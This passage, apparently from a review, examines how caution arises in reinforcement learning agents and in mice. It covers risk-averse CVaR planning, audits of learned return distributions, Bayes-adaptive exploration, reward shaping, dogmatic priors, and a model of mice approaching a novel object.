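The most cautious gambler almost always kept its 10 units, although the odds were probably very good. Under its initial belief, it has a 9 per cent chance of losing the first bet, so the worst 3 per cent of outcomes can all be losses. This resembles the self-censoring that Shen and Dayan describe in their modelled mice, except that here the agent is following its objective correctly.

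Rigter and colleagues also tested a planner that used α = 0.03 but averaged over the possible environments before planning, so it treated the 10/11 chance of winning as known. On that assumption, the probability of losing six games in a row is 1 in 1.8 million. Under the full belief it is almost 2 per cent, because each loss makes it more likely that the odds were bad from the start. The planner therefore underestimated the risk, and its return in the worst 3 per cent of episodes was 0, compared with 10 for the agent that used the full belief.

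The method works only on small problems because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. It also extends an earlier way of splitting static CVaR into steps, and Muni and colleagues cite later work showing that this way of splitting it can miss the best policy. The returns in the table are still valid because Rigter and colleagues measured them by running the agents, but the theory behind the method is less secure.

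### Are the learned risks real?

A risk-averse agent with a distributional network judges risk from its estimated return distributions, so its caution is only as reliable as those estimates. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) checked these estimates in 33 agents trained with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Prasad saved copies of the game at chosen moments, restarted each one 2,000 times for each of the agent's two best actions, and compared the actual returns with the learned distributions.

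Prasad looked for moments when an agent's network predicted a trade-off in risk, so that the better action depended on the agent's attitude to risk. The measure is

gap = average difference between matching quantiles − difference between the averages,

with both differences taken as positive numbers. For a certain 5 against an even chance of 0 or 10, the quantiles differ by 5 throughout and the averages by 0, so the gap is 5. For a certain 5 against a certain 7, both differences are 2 and the gap is 0, because every agent should prefer the 7.

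The audit refuted between 40 and 95 per cent of the top 2 per cent of predicted gaps, depending on the game and method, meaning that those gaps were larger than the restarts could plausibly support. After correcting for the number of tests, it confirmed none of the gaps at the 1,617 game states it examined. When Prasad shuffled the QR-DQN predictions among the states, 81 per cent of the top 2 per cent were refuted, compared with 79 per cent for the real predictions, so the networks assigned their largest predicted risks to states no better than chance would. In some Breakout states the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, but the network still predicted a trade-off.

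An audit that confirms nothing might be too strict, so Prasad built a corridor where the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average. The audit confirmed nearly all the real trade-offs there, and in a version with much smaller gambles it confirmed 96 to 100 per cent at every size. The networks can therefore learn clear, visible risks. In the MinAtar games, real trade-offs between the two best actions seem to be small or absent, so the audit is mainly evidence of false alarms and much weaker evidence about whether the networks would miss a serious danger.

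False alarms can still lead to bad decisions. Prasad took the states with the largest predicted gaps where one action really was safer, and compared the QR-DQN networks' risk-averse choice (α = 0.1) with the action that had the higher predicted average. In Breakout, the risk-averse choice was the safer action 81 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the higher-average action. In Seaquest, the figures were 34 and 63 per cent. Prasad found no way to tell from the network alone which kind of game an agent was in.

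Training the agents to maximise CVaR did not help, and 88 to 98 per cent of their largest predicted gaps still failed the audit. Averaging five networks led to eight confirmed gaps in Breakout but none in the other two games. Rescaling the predictions reduced the false alarms only by shrinking the gaps until the networks no longer predicted any real trade-off. The problem was unrelated to how well an agent played and was fully present after a sixth of the training.

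All the audited states came from the trained agents' own play, so the audit did not test the networks' predictions about unfamiliar situations.

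## Does an ideal Bayesian explorer become cautious without a danger term?

An agent can be cautious without a fear signal or a risk-averse objective if it has accurate beliefs about how common hazards are and can plan for everything it might learn. It does not need an exploration bonus either. Such an agent solves a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the framework that Rigter and colleagues combined with CVaR. In the standard version, the agent maximises ordinary expected return. The state combines the agent's physical situation with its whole history of observations, which determines its beliefs, and every action can change both.

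### The caterpillar and the bush

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush gives 150 per step; otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar can find out which only by eating there. Moving between the plants takes one step and gives a reward of −5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420.

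If the caterpillar tries the bush and finds food, it stays there, and its return is −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845. If the bush is empty, the caterpillar receives another −5 for going back and then eats the weed forever, for a return of about 351. The average return is 0.1 × 2,845 + 0.9 × 351 ≈ 600, so the best plan is to try the bush.

Compared with staying put, the caterpillar loses 69 if the bush is empty and gains 2,425 if it is rich, so exploring is worthwhile if the chance of a rich bush is above 2.8 per cent. If the chance were 2 per cent, a Bayes-optimal caterpillar would never explore and would sometimes miss a rich bush. The discount factor γ must also be high enough. With γ = 0.8, exploring is worth about 100 and staying is worth 105, so the caterpillar would stay.

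Many standard algorithms would not make the trip even with correct beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues describe them as certainty-equivalent, meaning that they plan as if their beliefs will never change. A caterpillar that plans this way compares fixed rules, such as "go to the bush and stay there" (worth 280) and "eat the weed" (worth 420), and overlooks the option of tasting the bush and then deciding. A bonus of more than 140 for setting off would correct this mistake.

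The calculation treats danger in the same way as food. Suppose that half of all bushes hide a spider that kills any caterpillar trying to eat there, a tenth are rich and the rest are empty. If death gives 0 from then on, the trip is worth 422 and the caterpillar still goes. If spiders lived in more than 51 per cent of bushes, it would stay on the weed. The caterpillar is therefore cautious without a danger term, but only to a limited extent, since it accepts an even chance of death for a one in ten chance of a feast. The objection to entering the door for a large enough reward applies here too.

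### Paying for a look

The same kind of calculation gave the cutoffs for q, the probability that the door is bad. The cutoff is 1/2 when a bad door is a trap and 10/11 when the agent can step back out, so the agent needs no separate rule to be more careful about irreversible mistakes.

The calculation also determines when the agent inspects first. Suppose q = 0.3 and looking through the keyhole takes one step, with no reward. The agent then has nine steps left, so looking is worth 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 9 = 15.3, compared with 14 for going straight in. If looking took two steps, it would be worth only 13.6, and the agent would enter without looking. At q = 0.05, even a one-step look isn't worth the delay. The agent pauses at the keyhole only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses from the delay, though an observer might take the pause for nervousness.

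### Less exploration than an optimist

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, compared this ideal with optimistic methods. Their algorithm adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward for an action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action, plus some imaginary tries that represent its prior. Strehl and Littman's bonus, β/√n, shrinks much more slowly. In the earlier example, where action B's reward was 0.2 lower than action A's and β was 1, the agent could try B up to 25 times with Strehl and Littman's bonus, but only up to 4 times with Kolter and Ng's bonus and no imaginary tries.

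The faster decline matches how quickly beliefs settle. One more observation changes the agent's predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the extra return it can expect from learning shrinks at the same rate. Kolter and Ng proved that, with β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, the algorithm is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about

|S||A|H⁶/ε²

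steps, ignoring logarithms. The usual bound for optimistic methods is |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³, but it measures the distance from the best policy for the true environment, which is a harder target.

An agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n can fail to ever reach that harder target. In Kolter and Ng's proof, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and another always gives slightly less than 3/4. After an unlucky run on the first arm, the agent switches to the second and never returns. For a suitable gap between the arms, this happens with a probability of at least 15 per cent. An exact Bayesian can make the same mistake. Kolter and Ng find this unsurprising, because exploration has no benefit if its results can't increase reward within the planning horizon. They call the optimists' exploration "extremely cautious", meaning careful not to miss anything, which is almost the opposite of caution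 about harm.

In a small test with five states, their algorithm collected more reward than Strehl and Littman's with β set to 2.5, the best value for both. The proof would have required a β of 72. A strong but wrong prior hurt performance because it made the agent confident in a poor model and also reduced its bonus. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) surveys other methods that stay close to the Bayesian policy, many of which also rely on optimism.

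### Two ways to misjudge a state

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position s would be worth under its initial beliefs, h₀. The value of information is what its history h adds:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

Without spiders, the value of opportunity for the caterpillar on its weed is 600, which includes the prospect of trying the bush. If the caterpillar learns that the bush is rich, its position is worth 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. If it learns that the bush is empty, its position is worth 420, so the information is worth −180. Bad news can have a negative value under this definition, but the expected value of the information is about +62.

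An imperfect agent can get either part wrong. Lidayan and colleagues classify pseudo-rewards, the extra rewards that designers use, by which part they signal and whether they attract or repel the agent.

| What the pseudo-reward does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attracts the agent to information | Prediction error, visit counts, information gain, bonuses for varied actions, skill discovery |
| Attracts it to promising states | Closeness to a goal, reaching a subgoal, keeping the ball |
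| Repels it from risky states | Surprise minimisation, information costs, penalties for overextending a robot's joints |
| Attracts it to both information and promising states | Optimism bonuses, rewards for completing a subtask for the first time |
| Attracts it to information and repels it from risky states | Empowerment, information capture |

On this account, exploration bonuses and danger penalties correct different mistakes, so an agent may need both. A bonus helps an agent that plans badly because it ignores what it will learn, while a penalty helps an agent that lacks knowledge, such as a robot that doesn't yet know that bending a joint too far will break it.

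The spider example shows how a penalty can replace a missing belief. A caterpillar that doesn't know about spiders, but otherwise plans perfectly, assigns a value of 637 to being at the bush. If half of all bushes hide spiders, the correct value is 450. A single penalty of 187 for arriving at the bush corrects the error, and the caterpillar makes the same decision as one with accurate beliefs.

A penalty works only if its trigger is correlated with harm. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that is penalised for surprise. The penalty keeps the taxi away from erratic drivers, but it could also make it detour around Times Square because the adverts are unpredictable. They suggest penalising only surprises that could cause accidents, which requires the designer to know in advance which surprises those are.

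Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, encourages the agent both to try different actions and to avoid situations where its actions stop having any effect. In earlier experiments, it led agents to barricade themselves against flowing lava and hide from predators. Nobody had to tell the agents that lava was harmful, but this approach works only for harms that take away control.

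### Penalties that cancel out

A penalty meant to correct for an agent's ignorance can still apply after the agent has learned what it didn't know. If the designer subtracted the 187 at every meal, a caterpillar that found a rich, spider-free bush would receive 150 − 187 = −37 per step there and go back to its weed.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number for how desirable each situation is, and adds

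F = γφ(now) − φ(one step ago)

to the reward. Suppose φ is −187 at the bush and 0 at the weed. The caterpillar pays 178 when it arrives. Every further step at the bush pays back 9.35, and the discounted sum of these payments is 178, so staying for ever costs nothing overall. If it leaves early, it gets the balance back at once. In general, the added rewards sum to −φ at the starting point, whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best.

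Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for potentials that depend on the physical state. Lidayan and colleagues extended the result to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, including what it has learned. They also proved that no other form of pseudo-reward preserves the Bayes-optimal way of learning in every problem.

In a test of this result, agents were trained to learn quickly in a game with two arms, one paying 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. Each agent had ten pulls. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid. Using this potential sped up training, and the agents still learned the best strategy. When the same number was used directly as a reward, the agents learned to keep pulling whichever arm paid first, even when it was the bad one.

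For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy for one environment, they proved a weaker guarantee. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policy that is best with the added reward eventually becomes almost optimal without it. This condition fits a potential that measures accumulated knowledge, which normally grows, better than one that measures danger, which should fall again when the agent retreats.

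The guarantee is a problem for safety because it means a potential-based penalty cannot change which policy is best under the agent's beliefs, so it cannot stop a caterpillar that plans perfectly but has never heard of spiders. The caterpillar takes into account that later steps will give back the penalty, so it still values the trip at 600 and sets off. If a spider then kills it and the episode ends, the standard convention sets the final potential to 0, so the fatal step cancels the whole penalty.

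An agent that learns by trial and error may still benefit from a danger penalty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a result by Wiewiora for agents that keep a table of values. Adding potential-based rewards to a learner whose estimates start at 0 leads to the same greedy choices as starting its estimates at the potential, φ. For these agents, a danger penalty of this form is therefore equivalent to a pessimistic initial value. The equivalence need not hold for neural networks. Adding a constant to every potential should make no difference in theory, but it can measurably affect how a network learns.

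### Dangers missing from the prior

An ideal Bayesian explorer's safety depends on how well its prior reflects the actual dangers. If 80 per cent of bushes hide spiders, 10 per cent are rich and 10 per cent are empty, the trip is worth 316 on average. A caterpillar whose prior contains no spiders still expects the trip to be worth 600, so it goes.

Exact planning is also infeasible for most problems. With two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, there are about a million possible histories after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. Some bandit problems are an exception, because a method called the Gittins index solves them exactly. Elsewhere the agent must approximate, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead, but a planner that looks three steps ahead cannot account for becoming trapped on the fourth.

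A prior that covers every possibility would include the missing hazards, but that does not make it sensible. AIXI, the idealised agent that escapes Cohen, Catt and Hutter's destruction theorem, gives some probability to every computable environment, including all the hazardous ones.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a Bayesian agent's prior can make it follow almost any policy because it expects deviating to be worse. Their construction works for any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever, and any small number ε above 0, with rewards and values between 0 and 1. It starts from ordinary beliefs about all computable environments and adds one more environment, which matches those beliefs as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever,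 which Leike and Hutter call hell.

The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary beliefs a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the agent thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that deviating leads to hell, so any deviation is worth less than 0.01 to it. It therefore keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that lever, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 for ever.

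Experience never corrects this belief, because both sets of beliefs predict the same observations while the agent obeys. Modest evidence would be enough to overturn it. Every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its ordinary weight, and seven observations that each favoured the ordinary beliefs two to one would make the ordinary beliefs more likely. But the agent can get such observations only by deviating.

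Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. Under it, an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, although tossing a coin would be right half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the theorem, in which the agent leaves the policy only when it expects very little reward from following it.

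The problem depends on traps, which are situations the agent can't recover from. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always recover, a Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead becomes optimal. If its beliefs allow for traps, the reasoning that keeps it out of real traps can also keep it away from imaginary ones forever.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is also designed to avoid similar hells, but its mentor's past behaviour determines what counts as safe. The dogmatic prior can make any behaviour count as safe, whether wise or foolish, so the designer has to choose a good one.

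One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would initially come from the ordinary beliefs, and the agent might then deviate. But if hell were real, a single deviation would send the agent there. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent using another such method, BayesExp, has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

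They regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, and nobody would choose it on purpose. But they know of no accepted test for a natural prior, so the designer still has to judge which fears are reasonable.

### Learning the prior from many tasks

An agent can also acquire a prior through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with memory on many related tasks to maximise its total reward in each one. The mixture of training tasks acts as the prior. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared such agents with exact Bayesian ones on prediction and bandit tasks. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other.

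In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether exploration appears without an exploration bonus. They trained a language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards, and scored it on a scale where random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1. On a three-armed bandit whose arms stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. It explored only when it could use what it found, scoring 0.04 when the arms changed after every episode and −0.05 when its memory was very short.

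They also used Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Only the goal gave a reward. In the example they show, the agent spent 9 per cent of its time steps in holes early on and 2 per cent later. Part of the drop may come from longer attempts, since a fall takes only one step however long the attempt lasts. The agent could fall and try again on the same grid, so it learned from its mistakes to avoid holes and did not have to get the first encounter right.

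Training can also make an agent too timid. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes how this happens when one arm is known to be fairly good. Early in training, the agent hasn't learned to use what it discovers, so trying other arms only lowers its reward. It learns to avoid those arms, so it never makes the discoveries it could learn to use. The paper proposes training one policy to explore and another to exploit.

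The approach now extends to language-model agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that its method solved 74.4 per cent of MineSweeper games within three attempts, compared with 60.4 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same memory of earlier attempts. Here too, hitting a mine uses up one of the agent's three attempts. *METTA* (2026) still lists exploration as a major challenge when evidence about the task is sparse or arrives late.

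A meta-trained agent could learn to refuse doors like the one in the example if enough of the doors in its training were traps. Its caution would come from other episodes that ended badly during training, not from a fear signal. A type of trap that never appeared in training would be missing from its prior, as spiders were from the caterpillar's.

### Is a hazard prior a danger term?

Like a danger term, the hazard prior is innate, concerns harm, and lowers the value of doors that might be traps. A sceptic could therefore say that the Bayesian account has only moved the danger term. For a single decision, the two can be impossible to tell apart. An agent with q = 0.55 values the door at 9, and so does one with q = 0.3 and a fixed penalty of 5 for entering. But the prior and the penalty have different effects when the situation changes.

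| Situation | q = 0.55, no penalty | q = 0.3, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untried door | 9 | 9 |
| Door that a look has shown to be safe | 20 | 15 |
| Untried door with 10 per step behind it | 45 | 65 |
| Untried door the agent can leave after one step | 14.0 | 11.7 |

The caution produced by the belief varies with the evidence, the size of the reward and whether the agent can recover, while the penalty is always 5. A designer could make the penalty vary too. In the first row, it equals the extra probability of a trap, 0.25, times the return of 20 that a trap would destroy. If the designer recalculated it this way for every situation and every new piece of evidence, the danger term would have exactly the same effect on how the agent values its options as the higher hazard prior.

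An ideal Bayesian agent therefore needs innate information about danger, but no separate reward for avoiding it. Where designers put that information is partly a practical question. Lidayan and colleagues note that prior knowledge can be hard to program into a neural network before it starts learning, which is one reason designers write penalties instead.

Even with an accurate prior, a Bayes-optimal agent lacks some of what people mean by caution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent is neutral about both risk and ambiguity. Given one chance to enter the door, it makes the same choice whether q = 0.3 comes from records of a thousand similar doors or is only a guess. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to this difference, as people often are.

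## Can behaviour show whether caution comes from beliefs or from risk aversion?

A mouse that keeps its distance from a new object may think the object is dangerous, or it may think danger is unlikely but give the worst outcomes extra weight. A designer can set an agent's hazard prior and its risk aversion separately, but someone watching an animal sees only what it does. Shen and Dayan tried to infer the causes of caution in 26 mice from their behaviour.

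### Twenty-six mice and a toy

The data come from an experiment that Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) describe in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*. Each mouse spent 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty arena, 60 cm square. The researchers then taped an unfamiliar object, usually a toy building brick, near one corner and let the mouse roam for 25 minutes a day on at least four more days. The object was harmless, and no predator appeared.

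A camera tracked each mouse's nose and tail whenever either came within 7 cm of the object. In a tail-behind approach, the nose stays closer to the object than the tail throughout the visit. In a tail-exposed approach, the tail is closer at some point. Akiti and colleagues interpret tail-behind approaches as risk assessment and tail-exposed approaches as engagement. Shen and Dayan call the two types cautious and confident.

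All 26 mice approached cautiously in the first ten minutes, but after that they differed. Shen and Dayan sorted them into three groups:

- Twelve "brave" mice switched to confident approach, spent a lot of time at the object and later lost interest.
- Five "intermediate" mice also switched, but the time they spent there did not fall.
- Nine "timid" mice never switched. Their cautious visits usually became less frequent but did not stop.

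These differences lasted across days. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with its time there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). It was not clearly related to how long the mouse had spent in the same corner before the object was there, so the mice were responding to the object rather than the corner.

### A hazard that rises and a bonus that drains

In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse chooses between staying in a safe "nest" (anywhere away from the object) and visiting the object for two, three or four steps. It imagines that a predator might detect it at the object. If detected, it either escapes or dies, and it is more likely to die if it approached confidently. The model is a BAMDP, so the mouse plans for how its beliefs will change.

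The chance of detection at step τ of a visit is

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)…(1 − θ_τ),

where each θ is an unknown probability that adds to the danger at that step. The first step carries no risk. If every θ is 25 per cent, the hazard is 25 per cent at step 2, 44 per cent at step 3 and 58 per cent at step 4. This is why the modelled mice make short visits and retreat in between. The hazard drops back to its starting level when they return to the nest, as if the predator had forgotten them.

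The mouse's belief about each θ has a mean and a spread. We can treat the belief as a record of imaginary past attempts, in which the mouse was detected a times and went undetected b times, with a mean of a/(a + b). Every time the mouse gets through that step undetected, b goes up by 1. If one mouse starts with a = 1 and b = 3 and another with a = 25 and b = 75, both estimate θ₂ at 25 per cent. After ten uneventful visits, the first mouse's estimate is 7 per cent, while the second's is still 23 per cent. Two animals can therefore be equally pessimistic at first but differ greatly in how quickly experience reassures them.

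The mouse approaches because of an exploration bonus, which it draws from a pool G. Each step at the object pays ωG and uses up that amount, while the pool refills at a steady rate f, up to its initial size G₀:

G ← min{(1 − ω)G + f, G₀}

Confident approach has a slightly higher ω, so it gives a larger bonus per step and drains the pool faster. In the fitted model, the first confident step gives a bonus of 1.1 whatever the size of the pool, and G₀ determines how long the bonus lasts. Without refilling, ten confident steps would reduce the bonus to 0.38 if G₀ were 11, but only to 0.66 if it were 22. The refilling represents forgetting, or the possibility that the object has changed. A fully Bayesian model would instead represent the mouse's beliefs about what the object might offer and calculate the value of learning more, but it would have been much harder to compute.

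Finally, each mouse has a risk level α for nested CVaR, which Shen and Dayan chose because it is efficient to compute. A low α makes the mouse plan as if detection and death were more likely than it believes.

### How timid mice censor themselves

A brave mouse in the model starts with a flexible belief that the hazard rises slowly. A few short, cautious visits reassure it, so it stays longer and approaches confidently. It then drains the pool faster than the pool refills and has to wait at the nest until another visit is worthwhile. This explains why its visits peak and later decline.

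A timid mouse starts with a less flexible belief that the hazard rises steeply, and it has a lower α. It also visits at first, because the bonus is large, but its pool of bonus runs down before its fear fades. The remaining bonus is then too small to outweigh the danger it still expects, so the mouse censors itself by visiting less often, which slows its learning. It still returns occasionally because the pool keeps refilling.

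Short visits also can't show the first mouse that longer visits are safe. Ten two-step visits can lower its estimate of θ₂ from 25 to 7 per cent, which reduces its estimated hazard at step 3 from 44 to 30 per cent. But the mouse learns nothing about θ₃ unless it makes a longer visit. If its estimate of θ₃ is 25 per cent, its estimated hazard at step 3 can't fall below 25 per cent, however many two-step visits it makes.

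Shen and Dayan's model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach the object confidently, because each uneventful visit makes it seem a little safer. The experiment was too short to test this.

### One ratio, many explanations

Shen and Dayan fitted each mouse separately by simulating the model with many different settings and keeping those that best reproduced its behaviour. For nearly every pattern of behaviour, they found a range of settings that reproduced it. A timid mouse could have a high α and a high expected hazard, or a low α and a low expected hazard. Because α and expected hazard were correlated among the successful settings for all the animals, Shen and Dayan could not tell from the fits which one made a mouse timid.

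In the door example, agents with different beliefs and different levels of risk aversion can make the same choice. An agent values the door at 20(1 − q/α), or at 0 if q is at least α, where q is the believed chance of a trap and a smaller α means more risk aversion. The path is worth 10. An agent with q = 0.6 and α = 1 is pessimistic but risk-neutral, and it values the door at 8. An agent with q = 0.3 and α = 0.5 gives it the same value, as does one with q = 0.06 and α = 0.1. All three stay on the path, and their choice depends only on the ratio q/α, which is 0.6 for each.

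Shen and Dayan also tested each explanation alone. Varying only the hazard priors between mice, with α fixed at 1, fitted the full range of behaviour equally well, but varying only α, with the same hazard prior for every mouse, did not. Some mice moved from cautious two-step visits to confident three-step visits, while others moved to confident four-step visits. Lowering α for a mouse that moves to four steps delays the switch and eventually prevents it, but never makes the mouse settle on three steps. To settle there, a mouse has to believe that the danger rises sharply between steps 3 and 4.

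This is weaker evidence for beliefs than it may seem, because the hazard prior has six adjustable numbers (a mean and a spread for each of three steps) while risk aversion has one, and a more flexible explanation will usually fit more patterns. The result does show that, at least within this model, a single scale from bold to risk-averse is too simple for these mice. Shen and Dayan report both comparisons but don't show the detailed results.

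Shen and Dayan also reduced each mouse's data to only four or five summary statistics, such as the time of the switch and the average length of visits. They fitted the full model's nine adjustable numbers to these statistics, so some ambiguity is unsurprising. The model also can't reproduce everything the mice did. For example, it only allows visits to get longer, but a few mice made shorter visits later on.

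### What would separate the two

Evidence can correct a belief, but it doesn't change α. Suppose the three agents at the door see reliable records of many similar doors.

| Initial belief q | α | Door's value at first | If 30% of doors are traps | If no doors are traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

If 30 per cent of the doors are traps, the first agent now goes in and the other two stay out, so their choices show who was pessimistic and who is risk-averse. If none are traps, all three go in, because there is no risk left to avoid.

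The object in Akiti and colleagues' experiment was harmless, so even a mouse that learned everything about it would not have revealed how risk-averse it was (its α). Forced exposure, which Shen and Dayan expect would speed up the switch to confident approach, has the same limitation. It would correct a pessimistic belief, but it would also calm a risk-averse mouse by teaching it that there was no danger. A better test would include some real risk, such as a puff of air on a fixed share of visits, give every mouse enough experience to learn that share, and then check whether the mice still differed.

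Shen and Dayan had hoped that growing familiarity would separate the two explanations within this one experiment. In their reply to reviewers, they say it is hard to prove to an animal that a single environment will never change, so separating the explanations would require a series of environments.

Akiti and colleagues changed the beliefs of one group of nine mice in advance by putting the object in their home cages for 30 minutes a day over several days before they met it in the arena. Shen and Dayan classed eight of these mice as brave and one as intermediate. Harmless experience with an object can remove most of the caution, as we would expect if beliefs matter.

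In the model fits, these mice had lower hazard priors than 11 brave mice that had never seen their object, which makes sense, but they also had significantly higher values of α. If α is a stable trait, playing near a toy brick should not change it. Shen and Dayan found the difference surprising and could not tell whether it was real, since the model can explain the same boldness with either a lower hazard prior or a higher α.

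### Balloons that really burst

Some tasks still involve risk after people have learned the odds. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player pumps up a virtual balloon and earns a little money with each pump, but loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated a version with five balloons, at most eight pumps per balloon and a fixed but initially unknown chance of bursting at each pump.

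If that chance is 10 per cent and the player knows it, k pumps earn k with probability 0.9^k. A risk-neutral player should choose all eight pumps. A player with α = 0.6 who applies CVaR to each balloon's earnings should stop after four. A risk-neutral player who wrongly believes the chance is 22 per cent should also stop after four. These last two players would behave the same way on the first balloon, but after enough balloons the pessimist would learn the true odds and move towards eight pumps, while the risk-averse player would stay at four. The pessimist can learn the odds despite stopping early because every pump carries the same risk.

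Even then, the estimate of α depends on which form of CVaR the researcher assumes. With α at 0.6, the four pumps are the best choice under precommitted CVaR, but five or six are best under nested CVaR. Sui and colleagues found that the precommitted version is more cautious within a balloon whenever α is below 1, the opposite of earlier examples. This is because a player who survives a pump has been lucky, and the precommitted version becomes more risk-averse after good luck. They only ran simulations, so their study does not show how people behave.

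A learner can also look risk-averse when it has neither a pessimistic prior nor a risk-averse objective. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes the hot-stove effect, in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience and so never discovers that it was unlucky. Suppose one option always pays 1 and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner that leaves the second option as soon as its average there falls below 1 has a 50 per cent chance of leaving after one try and a 62.5 per cent chance of leaving within three. If it leaves, it ends up with the safe option even though it cares only about the average. The timid mice got stuck in a similar way, but without any bad experience of the object.

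### A threat value instead of a belief

Akiti and colleagues had already explained the same behaviour with a model that involves no planning. In it, a mouse learns to predict threat by temporal-difference learning, just as other agents learn to predict reward. The new object starts with a positive threat value that differs between mice, and each mouse gradually learns that no harm follows.

A simplified version of the model has two positions, one near the object and one at it. Suppose the threat value starts at 0 near the object and 1 at it. Nothing bad happens on any visit, so each visit moves the value at the object halfway towards 0, and the value near the object halfway towards the value at it. Over four visits, the value near the object goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25. It rises before it falls because the initial value at the object spreads to the position before it. If the mouse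 stays away whenever the value near the object exceeds 0.4, it avoids the object after one visit and never makes the later visits that would lower the value. If the initial value at the object had been 0.6, the value near it would have peaked at 0.3 and the mouse would have kept learning. The actual model also includes uncertainty about the threat, which makes every mouse cautious at first.

This initial value acts like a pessimistic prior, but it is a number that learning adjusts, not a belief about how likely a predator is. The mice's caution could therefore come from at least three sources. The models also explain the early visits of timid mice differently. In Akiti and colleagues' model, these mice approach because the threat value has not yet spread to the point where they decide, whereas in Shen and Dayan's, they approach because the possible reward still outweighs the danger.

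Shen and Dayan's model covers more of the behaviour, including the length and frequency of visits and the fact that timid mice keep returning. But Shen and Dayan acknowledge that a mouse could produce exactly the same actions as their planner by following a ready-made habit, so the model's success doesn't show that mice calculate probabilities.

Akiti and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the tail of the striatum, a region involved in learning. Dopamine rose around the moment a mouse began to retreat from the object, and mice with stronger responses spent less time near it and took longer to expose their tails. The researchers then destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region in 17 mice, and these mice made more tail-exposed approaches than 17 mice given a sham operation. They propose that the dopamine response sets the initial threat value according to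 how physically striking an object is.

Measurements like these could eventually separate beliefs from risk aversion where behaviour alone cannot, but so far they haven't. Shen and Dayan suggest that the same dopamine signal could set the hazard prior or the expected harm from meeting a threat. Caution can also change without new evidence about an object. Hunger, for example, is not evidence about whether a toy brick is safe, but *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* links hungry mice's greater exploration of new objects to weaker dopamine signals in this region.

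### Two parts in the model, one value in the plan

The fitted model treats the hazard and the exploration bonus separately, but this doesn't show that mice have a separate danger signal. Shen and Dayan built that separation into the model, and they did not compare it with a model in which a single novelty signal serves as both. They say that removing any setting other than α makes some of the mice difficult to fit. That supports including both the hazard and the bonus in this model, but it doesn't rule out a different model with a single signal.

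The timid mice give some reason to think that two quantities are involved. They visited the object less as it became familiar, but stayed cautious when they did visit. This combination is hard to explain with a Wundt curve, in which aversion to novelty fades before attraction does. A mouse that followed such a curve should lose its caution before it loses interest in the object.

Even so, the hazard in the model is a belief about the chance of detection, not an extra penalty. The planner combines this belief with the penalty for dying and the exploration bonus to compute a single value for each action. The model also can't show whether the hazard prior is innate, because the mice may have formed it from earlier experience with other objects.

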